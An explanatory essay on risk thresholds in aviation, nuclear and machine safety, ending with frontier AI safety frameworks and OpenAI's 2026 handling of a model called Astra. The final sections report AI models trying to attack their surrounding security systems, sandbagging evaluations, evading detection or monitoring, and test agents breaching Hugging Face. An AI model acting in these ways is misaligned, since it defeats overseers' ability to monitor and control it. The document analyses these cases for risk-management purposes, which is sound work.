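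Colson and Cooke found that performance weights tended to do better when the best expert on the panel was well calibrated. In a study called San Diego, performance weights did worse than equal weights, however many seed questions the researchers used to set them.

Seed questions can distort the experts' weights when their answers are related. If an analyst asks about solvent levels in ten paint booths during a week when cold weather kept all the doors shut, a careful expert who didn't know about the weather may give estimates that are too low on nearly every question. Calleo found that in simulations with related questions, the usual score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although this estimate depends on how the relationships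 are modelled.

### Rare catastrophes

Few catastrophes have happened, so suitable seed questions about them are hard to find. Suppose one expert gives each of 100 unrelated accidents a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, and another gives each of them 1 in 10,000. The chance that none of the accidents happens this year is 90% if the first expert is right and 99% if the second is. A year without accidents is therefore very weak evidence about which expert to trust, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

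An analyst can ask about more common events instead, such as pump failures. But an expert who estimates these well may know much less about how several failures could combine into an explosion.

Experts may also share a mistaken assumption. Lowry, Fritschi and colleagues (2022), in *Use of expert elicitation in the field of occupational hygiene*, asked four certified hygienists, each with at least 15 years' experience in mining, to estimate three kinds of dust exposure in four jobs. All four put the most common concentration above the measured value in all 12 cases, sometimes only slightly, so no weighted average of their estimates could have matched the measured values.

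The error was on the cautious side, but organisations can't count on errors being cautious. The hygienists in the study by Vadali and colleagues tended to underestimate exposure before their training. Lowry and colleagues could detect the shared error because they had at least 200 air samples for each case. Nobody would have comparable data for a disaster that has never happened.

A perfectly calibrated expert's 90% range should miss the truth one time in ten, and many experts miss more often. In 7 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, even the best expert failed a calibration test at the 5% level. Pooling can widen the range, but it can't account for a cause of failure that nobody on the panel has considered.

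### What a range adds to "medium"

Suppose a firm could prevent a fire that would cost $1 million by spending $50,000 a year. On cost alone, this is worthwhile if the yearly probability of a fire is above 5%. If the firm defines "medium" as 1 to 10%, knowing that the risk is medium doesn't settle the decision. A 5–95% range may do so:

| Panel's range for the yearly probability | Decision on cost alone |
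|---|---|
| 1 to 3% | Don't buy the protection |
| 6 to 9% | Buy it |
| 0.5 to 30% | The range doesn't settle it, so more information may be worth paying for |

The first two ranges both fall entirely within "medium" but lead to opposite decisions. In the third case, the manager can see how uncertain the panel is, which a single word would not show. The manager would learn even less from an undefined "medium", because people interpret such words differently.

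A rating of "medium" is useful when the firm has already attached a response to it, because a supervisor can act without interpreting a probability. If the firm asks experts for probability ranges instead, it can still get that benefit by setting a rule for converting ranges into tiers, but it can't recover the original range from a tier.

Even a well-calibrated 5–95% range can leave out the outcomes that contribute most to the average loss. If the range for the cost of a fire is $10,000 to $1 million, the 90% of fires within it contribute at most $0.9 million to the average cost. If the worst 5% of fires cost $100 million each, they contribute $5 million. A panel assessing a potentially catastrophic hazard should therefore also estimate how bad the outcomes above the 95% value could be.

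## Thresholds in aviation, nuclear power and machine safety

A firm that can put a price on a fire can calculate the yearly probability at which protection pays for itself. Deaths have no such break-even point until somebody decides how likely a death may be. Once society has chosen a limit, an analyst must estimate whether a design meets it, and an authority must check the estimate. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls setting safety criteria a "predominantly social and political task" and separates it from the technical work of estimating risk.

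### One in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners in the United States. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) tells manufacturers how they can show that an aircraft's systems are safe enough. It pairs each class of severity with a maximum average probability:

| Severity | Typical effects | Maximum probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
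| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The limits apply to a failure condition, which is an effect on the aircraft or the people in it, whatever combination of faults causes it. Loss of all hydraulic power is one example. Failure conditions with no effect on safety have no limit, and manufacturers don't have to calculate the probability of minor ones. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule behind the guidance, standardised the criteria across systems, including flight controls and engines.

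The figure of one in a billion dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators started from the accident rate of the time:

Severe accidents from all causes: 1 in 1 million flight hours  
Share caused by aircraft systems, about 10%: 1 in 10 million  
Divided among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions: 1 in 1 billion

The first line was roughly the risk passengers already accepted, and the other two were an estimate and a convenient assumption. Regulators gave each failure condition an equal share of the 1 in 10 million limit because it would have been impractical to analyse every hazard together to show that the total stayed below it.

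If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours in total. A catastrophic failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 6% chance of ever happening in that fleet. If the type had 100 such conditions, the fleet could expect six catastrophes. The FAA stresses that its values aren't accident-rate goals. It has kept them because airliners designed to these values and the other design rules have been acceptably safe in service.

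The most important of those other rules is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. If one broken bolt would cause a catastrophe, a manufacturer can't satisfy the FAA by calculating that the bolt will break less than once in a billion hours. The FAA also won't accept a calculated probability if experience shows that the failure can happen.

The limits also determine how often airlines check their aircraft. If a backup can fail without anyone noticing, FAA accepts a design in which its failure rate multiplied by the time between checks is no more than 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours therefore needs a check every 100 hours. A catastrophe that requires the main system to fail as well then meets the limit if the main system fails no more than once in a million hours:

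1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

The severity class is still chosen by judgement, a step the FAA calls "necessarily qualitative". Moving a failure from hazardous to catastrophic makes the probability limit a hundred times stricter, and for passengers the boundary between these classes lies between one death and two. Small errors in the calculated probability matter little by comparison, since the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

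### Safety goals for reactors

The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The NRC took "no significant" additional risk to mean at most 0.1% of the risk people already face. It applies this limit to sudden deaths within a mile of the plant and to cancer deaths within ten miles.

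Industry guidance that NRC endorsed in 2020 turns the percentages into yearly probabilities, which also show the background risks they assume:

Sudden death: 0.1% of 5 in 10,000 = 5 in 10 million  
Death from cancer: 0.1% of 2 in 1,000 = 2 in 1 million

Others had proposed quite different limits. In 1981 an industry association suggested a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 for the most exposed person. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000, which he considered comparable to the accepted risks of routine living, and a design target of 1 in 100 million. The proposals differed because Starr and the association had different ideas of an acceptable risk, so better reactor data wouldn't have settled which one NRC should adopt.

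The number of deaths near a plant is hard to predict, so NRC also uses benchmarks for what happens inside the plant. Damage to the reactor core should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation. If the containment building fails in at most one in ten cases of core damage, a large release of radioactive material happens less than once in 100,000 years. NRC uses both figures to judge changes to existing plants, but it counts only releases early enough to harm people before they can evacuate.

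A benchmark can turn out stricter than the goal it represents. The 1986 policy also proposed a limit of one large release in a million years, without defining "large". NRC staff spent years looking for a definition. In 1993 they found that any definition they chose would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and they gave up the search with the Commission's approval.

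To estimate how often a core would be damaged, analysts use event trees and fault trees. An event tree begins with something going wrong and follows what happens as each protective system works or fails. A fault tree begins with the failure of one of those systems and works back to the component faults that could cause it. With invented numbers, one path through an event tree might be:

The plant loses power from the grid: 0.02 per year  
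Both backup generators fail separately: 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004  
Both fail from a shared cause, such as bad fuel: 0.001  
Nobody restores power in time: 0.1  
Core damage: 0.02 × (0.0004 + 0.001) × 0.1 = 0.0000028 per year

The middle two lines come from a fault tree. The analyst adds up all the paths that lead to core damage and compares the total with 1 in 10,000. This path uses about 3% of that allowance. If the analyst had left out the shared cause, the result would have been less than a third as high.

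Nuclear plants obtain licences by complying with NRC's detailed regulations, and they don't have to prove that they meet its safety goals. In 1990 the Commission decided that risk estimates were too uncertain to require that proof. In 2000 it told its staff to state in the policy that the safety goals are "goals" and not limits, but it never issued the revised policy.

The choice of what to count matters as much as the percentage. The two numerical health goals cover death but not contaminated land, so a plant could meet both and still risk making a town uninhabitable. The Commission's staff pointed out after Chernobyl that contamination can be a major effect of an accident. The Commission considered a broader approach again after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but decided only to update its guidance on costs and benefits.

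### Britain's limits on individual risk

In Britain, HSE works with yearly risks of death and has separate limits for workers and the public:

| Yearly risk of death | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Normally unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if reduced as far as reasonably practicable | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million |

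A yearly risk of 1 in 5,000 can be tolerable for a factory worker but is normally unacceptable for someone living near the factory, because the limit for workers is higher. A common justification for the higher limit is that workers are paid and have some choice about the job.

An employer who meets the upper limit must still reduce the risk further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This duty formally applies at every level of risk, but below 1 in a million, HSE doesn't usually ask for further reductions.

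Suppose 50 workers each face a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000, and a new guard would halve it for 20 years. The firm values preventing a death at £2 million:

Deaths prevented: 50 × 0.0001 × 20 = 0.1  
Value: 0.1 × £2 million = £200,000

An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject a guard that costs £300,000 and provides a benefit of £200,000. The British duty would probably require it, because the cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A cost of £10 million would be grossly disproportionate. No fixed ratio defines gross disproportion, so part of the limit remains a judgement about each case.

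The American health goals, at 5 in 10 million and 2 in 1 million, are close to Britain's "broadly acceptable" line. In practice, the British limits are stricter for an employer whose risks fall in the middle range, because it has to justify every improvement it decides not to make.

### From a tolerable risk to a reliable device

A limit on the risk of death doesn't tell an engineer how reliable a particular safety device must be. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, provides four safety integrity levels for this purpose. For a device that has to act no more than about once a year, such as a trip that shuts off gas when the pressure is too high, the levels are ranges of the probability that it fails when needed. For one that works continuously, they are ranges of dangerous failures per hour:

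| Integrity level | Probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers can work out the required integrity level in several ways. In layer-of-protection analysis, they multiply the frequency of the initial fault by the probability that each existing safeguard fails. With a risk graph, the team chooses a category for each of several factors, such as how often people are present, and follows the branches to an integrity level. The two methods can give different levels for the same device.

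Take the gas trip, with invented numbers. The firm's limit for this accident is 2 deaths in 100,000 years. Layer-of-protection analysis gives:

The pressure control fails: 0.2 times per year  
The operator doesn't respond to the alarm: 0.1  
Somebody is close enough to be killed: 0.3  
Deaths without the trip: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006 per year  
Allowed probability that the trip fails: 0.00002 ÷ 0.006 = 0.0033, which is level 2

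The team then uses a risk graph whose designer counted every category at its upper end:

Dangerous pressure after the alarm: 0.02 times per year, in the category 0.01 to 0.1, which counts as 0.1  
Somebody is present: 30% of the time, in the category "more than 10%", which counts as 1  
Allowed probability that the trip fails: 0.00002 ÷ (0.1 × 1) = 0.0002, which is level 3

The team made the same judgements and used the same limit both times, so the difference comes entirely from rounding in the risk graph. If the designer had used values near the middle of each category, 0.03 and 0.3, the graph would also have given level 2.

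The lower level may still be wrong. If the alarm uses the same pressure sensor as the control system, a broken sensor disables both, so the team can't count the alarm as a separate safeguard for that fault. In the worst case, where every control failure comes from the sensor, the allowed probability falls to 0.00033, and layer-of-protection analysis also gives level 3.

### One rating in a car

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to cars. It sets no numerical limit on deaths, and its classes from A to D come from the sum of the severity, exposure and controllability ratings.

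Suppose a fault in the electric power steering could turn the wheels at motorway speed. A crash would probably be fatal, which is severity 3. People drive on motorways for more than a tenth of their time on the road, which is exposure 4. If fewer than 90% of drivers could keep control, controllability is 3:

3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is class D

The engineers then reconsider and decide that slightly more than 90% of drivers could hold the car in its lane. This lowers controllability to 2:

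3 + 4 + 2 = 9, which is class C

The standard's target for class D is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours, and for class C it is less than one in 10 million hours. Changing the estimate from 89% to 91% of drivers therefore allows ten times as many failures. A test with volunteers could narrow the uncertainty, but it would have to be very large to distinguish 89% from 91%, and volunteers who expect a fault may react faster than ordinary drivers.

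The targets for cars and aircraft aren't directly comparable, because a car model can accumulate far more hours. A million cars, each driven for 300 hours a year, accumulate 300 million hours. At the class D target, the fleet could have up to three such steering failures a year, though not all of them would happen on a motorway or end in a crash. The class doesn't depend on how many cars the manufacturer sells.

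### What the numbers rest on

Nobody can verify a failure rate of one per billion hours by testing alone. To be 95% confident of it, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 300,000 years with one aircraft. Engineers instead measure the failure rates of individual components, which fail often enough to count, and use them to calculate how often the failures would coincide.

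The component data are not very precise, so the FAA expects manufacturers to allow for the uncertainty cautiously. For hazardous and catastrophic failures, it usually expects qualitative analysis as well as a calculation. For simple, conventional systems, a good record on similar aircraft may be enough without a calculation.

Aviation has a long service record to compare the overall result against. In reactors, core damage is so rare that decades without it give little evidence of whether its frequency is 1 in 10,000 per year or ten times lower. The NRC therefore has to rely more on its models.

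Common causes can undermine the calculation that makes very low probabilities possible. Suppose two flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours:

Both fail in the same hour by coincidence: 1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion  
Both fail because 1% of failures affect both: 1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

The first result is a tenth of the limit for a catastrophe, and the second is a hundred times the limit. The FAA treats failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. The manufacturer has to look for anything that could link the failures, such as leaking fluids, shared power supplies and repeated maintenance errors.

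Human error is harder to include because the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of errors by pilots or mechanics. If the crew can recognise a failure and the response doesn't overload them, the manufacturer may assume that they will respond correctly. Suppose a failure happens once in 100,000 hours and is harmless if the crew responds correctly. If they fail to do so one time in a hundred, and the aircraft then crashes, there will be one crash in 10 million hours, but the manufacturer's calculation will leave it out. The FAA does require manufacturers to consult pilots and human-factors specialists and to consider what happens if the crew does nothing. In complex cases it may want simulator or flight tests.

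Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem with the quality of plant management. In 1987 the NRC's advisory committee wanted a separate objective for how well a plant is run, because the available methods mainly assessed its design. The Commission agreed that operation was vital to safety but thought its quality could not be quantified in the same way as the other objectives.

Software fails when particular conditions expose a mistake in its requirements or code, not because it wears out, and every copy contains the same mistake. Complex systems have too many possible states to test them all, so the FAA asks for "development assurance", planned checks of the requirements, design and code. The more severe the possible failure, the more rigorous the checks must be. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 also require stricter development at higher safety integrity levels. For software, a tier first defined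 by a failure probability therefore determines which development practices are required, but following them doesn't prove that the code achieves that probability.

Regulators sometimes use no number. The FAA couldn't define suitable scenarios for evacuation slides and emergency lighting because evacuations vary too much, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. A low risk total in either field covers only the causes that analysts could include.

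### Who checks the estimate

The aircraft manufacturer does the safety analysis, and the FAA decides whether it shows compliance. The FAA describes a result that meets the numerical guideline as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence". The manufacturer must list the sources of the failure rates and justify the assumptions, so an FAA engineer can question one input without redoing the whole analysis. IEC 61508 also requires an independent assessment, and the assessor must be more independent of the project at higher integrity levels.

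An independent check doesn't have to re-estimate the whole risk. In the gas-trip example, an outsider who asked where the alarm gets its signal could find the shared sensor without recalculating anything. But the checker needs enough knowledge to ask that question and enough authority to delay the project until someone answers it.

Part 53, a new licensing route for American nuclear reactors, keeps a fixed limit for design-basis accidents, which are the accidents a plant must be built to withstand. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), this limit is a radiation dose of 25 rem around the site. For other accidents, the rule uses broader measures of risk. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that applicants propose these measures and the related performance objectives, and that probabilistic risk assessment moves from a supporting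 role to a central one. The company that estimates the risk can therefore also propose the standard for judging it, which makes the regulator's review more important.

NRC also wants to make its older rules less cautious. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports on a July 2026 proposal that NRC's chairman said would remove "unnecessary conservatism". Some of the caution may be unnecessary, since a sample of plants had already done better than the health goals by 1990. But the Commission said then that this might or might not mean the rules were too strict, and safety margins also protect against errors and omissions in risk estimates.

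The independent committee that helped to develop the safety goals is getting a smaller role. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that a rule published in November limits the committee to legally required reviews and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The rule also ends the committee's regular reviews of NRC's safety research. It is due to take effect in February 2027 unless NRC receives significant objections. NRC's chairman argues that the change will focus the committee's expertise where it matters most.

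Another 2026 NRC rule lets companies build on earlier authorisations of demonstration reactors by the Energy Department or the military. Critics worried that this could bypass independent civilian oversight, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. NRC replied that applicants must still meet all its requirements and that it will still review their designs independently. Reusing good test data needn't weaken a review, but NRC staff must be able to tell whether the data apply to the new design. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced" people.

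## Capability tiers in frontier AI safety frameworks

An aircraft manufacturer has to convince the FAA that its design is safe enough, but the companies that develop the most capable AI models mostly make that decision themselves, under rules they write and publish called frontier AI safety frameworks. Twelve companies had published one by late 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

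Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, each of which describes something a model can do, such as helping a beginner make a known biological weapon. A model that reaches a threshold must have certain safeguards. A capability is a hazard, like xylene in a sealed tin. The risk also depends on who can use the model, what stops them from misusing it, and how the model behaves when unsupervised.

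### The developers' tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability, each with a High and a Critical threshold. A High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical one could open a new route with no ready precedent. In simplified form, the thresholds are:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
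| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

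Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model that reaches the High capability level. For a model that reaches Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan a release. The framework once had "low" and "medium" levels, but OpenAI dropped them because they played no part in its decisions. As a result, outsiders can no longer see from a public "medium" rating that a model is getting closer to High.

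Only one of the six thresholds has a number. AI research counts as Critical if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. This is a measurement on a ratio scale, but the company calls it a lagging indicator, because the acceleration would have been under way for months before anyone could confirm it. The alternative test, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", has no number.

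OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the company's legal obligations in California and the European Union. It has three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and loss of control. In cyber offence and biology, Tier 3 repeats the older framework's definition of Critical almost word for word. Tier 2 roughly matches High, though for cyber offence it adds that the model must give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations".

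OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers combine abilities that needn't develop together. At Tier 2, a model performs long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably show whether it is escaping human control. OpenAI doesn't explain where it would place a model that is excellent at engineering but very poor at hiding what it does. It describes most of these tiers as exploratory, and it has published none for harmful manipulation, which it prefers to address by monitoring models after release.

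Anthropic describes the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, as a set of if-then commitments under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and is organised around a safety roadmap and risk reports, with external review. An appendix now covers the AI Safety Levels that were central to earlier versions. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones.

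Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. They mark the point at which a model, without mitigation, could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company also sets alert thresholds for its tests, which a model should cross before it reaches a critical level.

The three companies draw similar lines, especially between known and novel biological weapons, but they define their tiers differently. A "critical" capability at Google DeepMind isn't necessarily Critical at OpenAI, so tier names aren't a sound basis for comparing models across companies.

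### Why capabilities rather than risks

Developers can test a capability before anyone has been harmed. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with older industries, which developed their safety practices by learning from accidents. That approach may not work for AI, because its capabilities can improve quickly and some possible harms are irreversible. OpenAI similarly argues that new risks may require significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

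Capability tiers also avoid some questions that testing a model cannot answer. For example, the probability of a biological attack depends on how many people want to carry one out, which a benchmark cannot measure. Because the response to each tier is fixed in advance, at least in outline, a company can also prepare for it. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

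The drawback is that the order of capabilities may not be the order of risks. With invented numbers, suppose that one user in 100,000 wants to carry out an attack:

Strong model, 1,000 approved users, 50% chance of success: 1,000 × 0.00001 × 0.5 = 0.005 attacks  
Weak model, 100 million users, 0.1% chance of success: 100,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.001 = 1 attack

The weak model poses 200 times the risk that the strong one does. If the weak model is below the High threshold, the Preparedness Framework doesn't require the safeguards that the strong one needs, although OpenAI has other protections for less capable models.

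*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that what a frontier system can do depends on the context, the prompts, the tools and the other systems it interacts with. The review is based on safety standards that define risk by the probability and severity of harm, and it warns that some emerging AI safety practices may undermine established risk management. A capability tier covers only part of what those standards require, and the rest has to come from a separate assessment of the safeguards, which OpenAI calls a Safeguards Report.

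### How OpenAI places a model

The Preparedness Framework describes the procedure in some detail, and every step involves judgement:

| Step | Judgement required |
|---|---|
| Describe how a capability could lead to severe harm (the threat model) and define the thresholds | Which attackers and routes to consider |
| Run automated tests that stand in for the real capability | How closely success on the test resembles success in the world |
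| Compare the scores with "indicative thresholds" set in advance | Where to put the cut-offs |
| If necessary, bring in experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluators | Whom to ask, and how much weight to give them |
| Decide whether the model has reached the threshold | How to combine all the evidence |

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, makes the final assessment. It isn't bound by the scores, because OpenAI wants a "holistic judgment" that also considers, for example, how sound the tests were. The company's leadership can accept or reject the panel's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

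OpenAI can't ask a novice to build a biological weapon, so it uses automated tests as proxies. The tests cover information about five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. Even if a model answers every question correctly, a novice using it may still ruin every culture. A model may also fail a question whose answer a determined attacker could easily look up.

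OpenAI tries to get the best performance it can from a model by testing it with the most capable settings, good supporting software and a version that rarely refuses. It still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may find a better method later. The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that some tests can help to rule out a capability, but that passing them doesn't establish it. Using tests to rule out a capability is hard to reconcile with treating results as a lower bound, because a poor score rules out a capability only if the testers have seen the best the model can do. The model might even underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case, OpenAI says it would use a test method that overcomes the problem or a cautious upper estimate.

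The definitions leave room for disagreement even when the measurements are perfect. If a model raises a novice's chance of making a known pathogen from 1% to 3%, one expert may call the increase meaningful because the chance has tripled, and another may disagree because 97% of novices still fail. More testing can't settle the argument, because both accept the result. The terms "reasonably hardened", "many" and "substantial" cause the same difficulty.

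It is unknown how often another panel would have placed an OpenAI model at a different level. The studies of exposure tools had several people assess the same job, but OpenAI publishes one decision per model. The company could measure the disagreement by giving the same test results to several independent panels and having each place the model without talking to the others.

### Astra and "cannot rule out"

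On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the previous night, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at the High level.

Before it had settled the question, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent. The company estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

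The "cannot rule out" standard reverses the burden of proof, so OpenAI needed only a lack of convincing evidence that Astra was below the threshold. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has taken this approach with other models "out of an abundance of caution".

An example with invented numbers shows what difference the rule makes. Suppose that one new model in ten is Critical, and that a test flags 90% of Critical models and 20% of the others:

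Chance that a flagged model is Critical: 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.18) = 33%  
Chance that an unflagged model is Critical: 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.72) = 1.4%

A company that acts only when a model is more likely than not to be Critical would leave the flagged model at High. A company that treats any chance above 5% as "not ruled out" would move it up to Critical, and would be wrong two times out of three. The second policy can still be better. If missing a Critical model does 50 times as much damage as restricting a harmless one, the company should act whenever the chance that a model is Critical is above 1 in 51, or about 2%.

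No test can reduce the chance that a model is Critical to zero, so ruling that out always requires a cut-off probability. OpenAI hasn't published one, so two careful panels could agree that Astra had a 3% chance of being Critical and still disagree about whether they had ruled it out.

The determination followed on 1 September, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents three main pieces of evidence for it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. On that test, Astra gained control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments,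 Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

The perfect score is the least informative result because, even without the contamination, a test can't distinguish a model that gets a perfect score from a much stronger one. The attacks on the browser and the operating system are better evidence, because they required Astra to find new flaws and combine them.

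The evidence doesn't exactly match the definition of the Critical threshold. The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the announcement describes only one browser and one operating system besides the V8 flaws. The threshold also requires the model to work without human intervention, while OpenAI's summary says Astra works "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker condition. The announcement doesn't give a score that would have counted as Critical on any of the tests. The company must have decided that these results were close enough, which seems reasonable given how widely people use browsers and operating systems.

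A loose reading did no harm here because it led to more safeguards. But the same flexibility could keep another model just below a threshold, and outsiders would find that harder to notice because a company has less to announce when nothing changes.

OpenAI has already made the opposite error and given a model too little protection. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

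### Release at the Critical level

Placing Astra at Critical didn't prevent its release. The framework's test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI concluded in the same announcement that they did. At first, it limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

The company reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time:

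1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 0.59

This overstates the danger, because repeated attempts aren't independent and classifiers and account monitoring may stop an attacker whom the model doesn't refuse. But "sufficiently" has no numerical threshold, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 91.5% was comfortably or barely enough.

OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is more reassuring the more tests OpenAI ran. If it ran 100, for instance, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3%.

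In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The Critical entries required it to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, but didn't list those safeguards. OpenAI therefore worked out the standard while it was already dealing with the model, and explained it in a series of posts. Its safeguards may well be good, but there was no earlier Critical standard to check them against.

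On 18 August OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. No new version appears to have come out by December 2026, so version 2 appears to still be in force. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, describes new procedures. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company also uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It mentions holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards, so a model's capability level is no longer the only thing that can delay it.

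### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Capability tiers describe what a model can do. The laws that refer to developers' frameworks describe harm instead, and several of them use nearly the same figures:

| Document | People | Money | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's law, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it | Single incident; "foreseeable and material" risk |
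| *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Single incident; "foreseeable and material" risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill, as reported | More than 50 dead or injured | More than $1 billion in damage | Imminent threat |
| *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None of these |

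Small differences in wording can affect whether an event counts. An attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 60 would exceed California's limit but not the figure of 50 deaths in OpenAI's document. OpenAI could still count the attack, because its definition covers severe harm more generally and gives the figure as one example. A cyberattack that stopped payments for a week might cost businesses $2 billion without damaging any property, and lawyers could dispute whether that was a loss of property.

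The threshold applies only to single incidents, so it doesn't capture losses that build up across many. A thousand thefts of $2 million each add up to $2 billion, but none of them comes near the threshold. The military risk matrix had the same weakness with small, frequent leaks.

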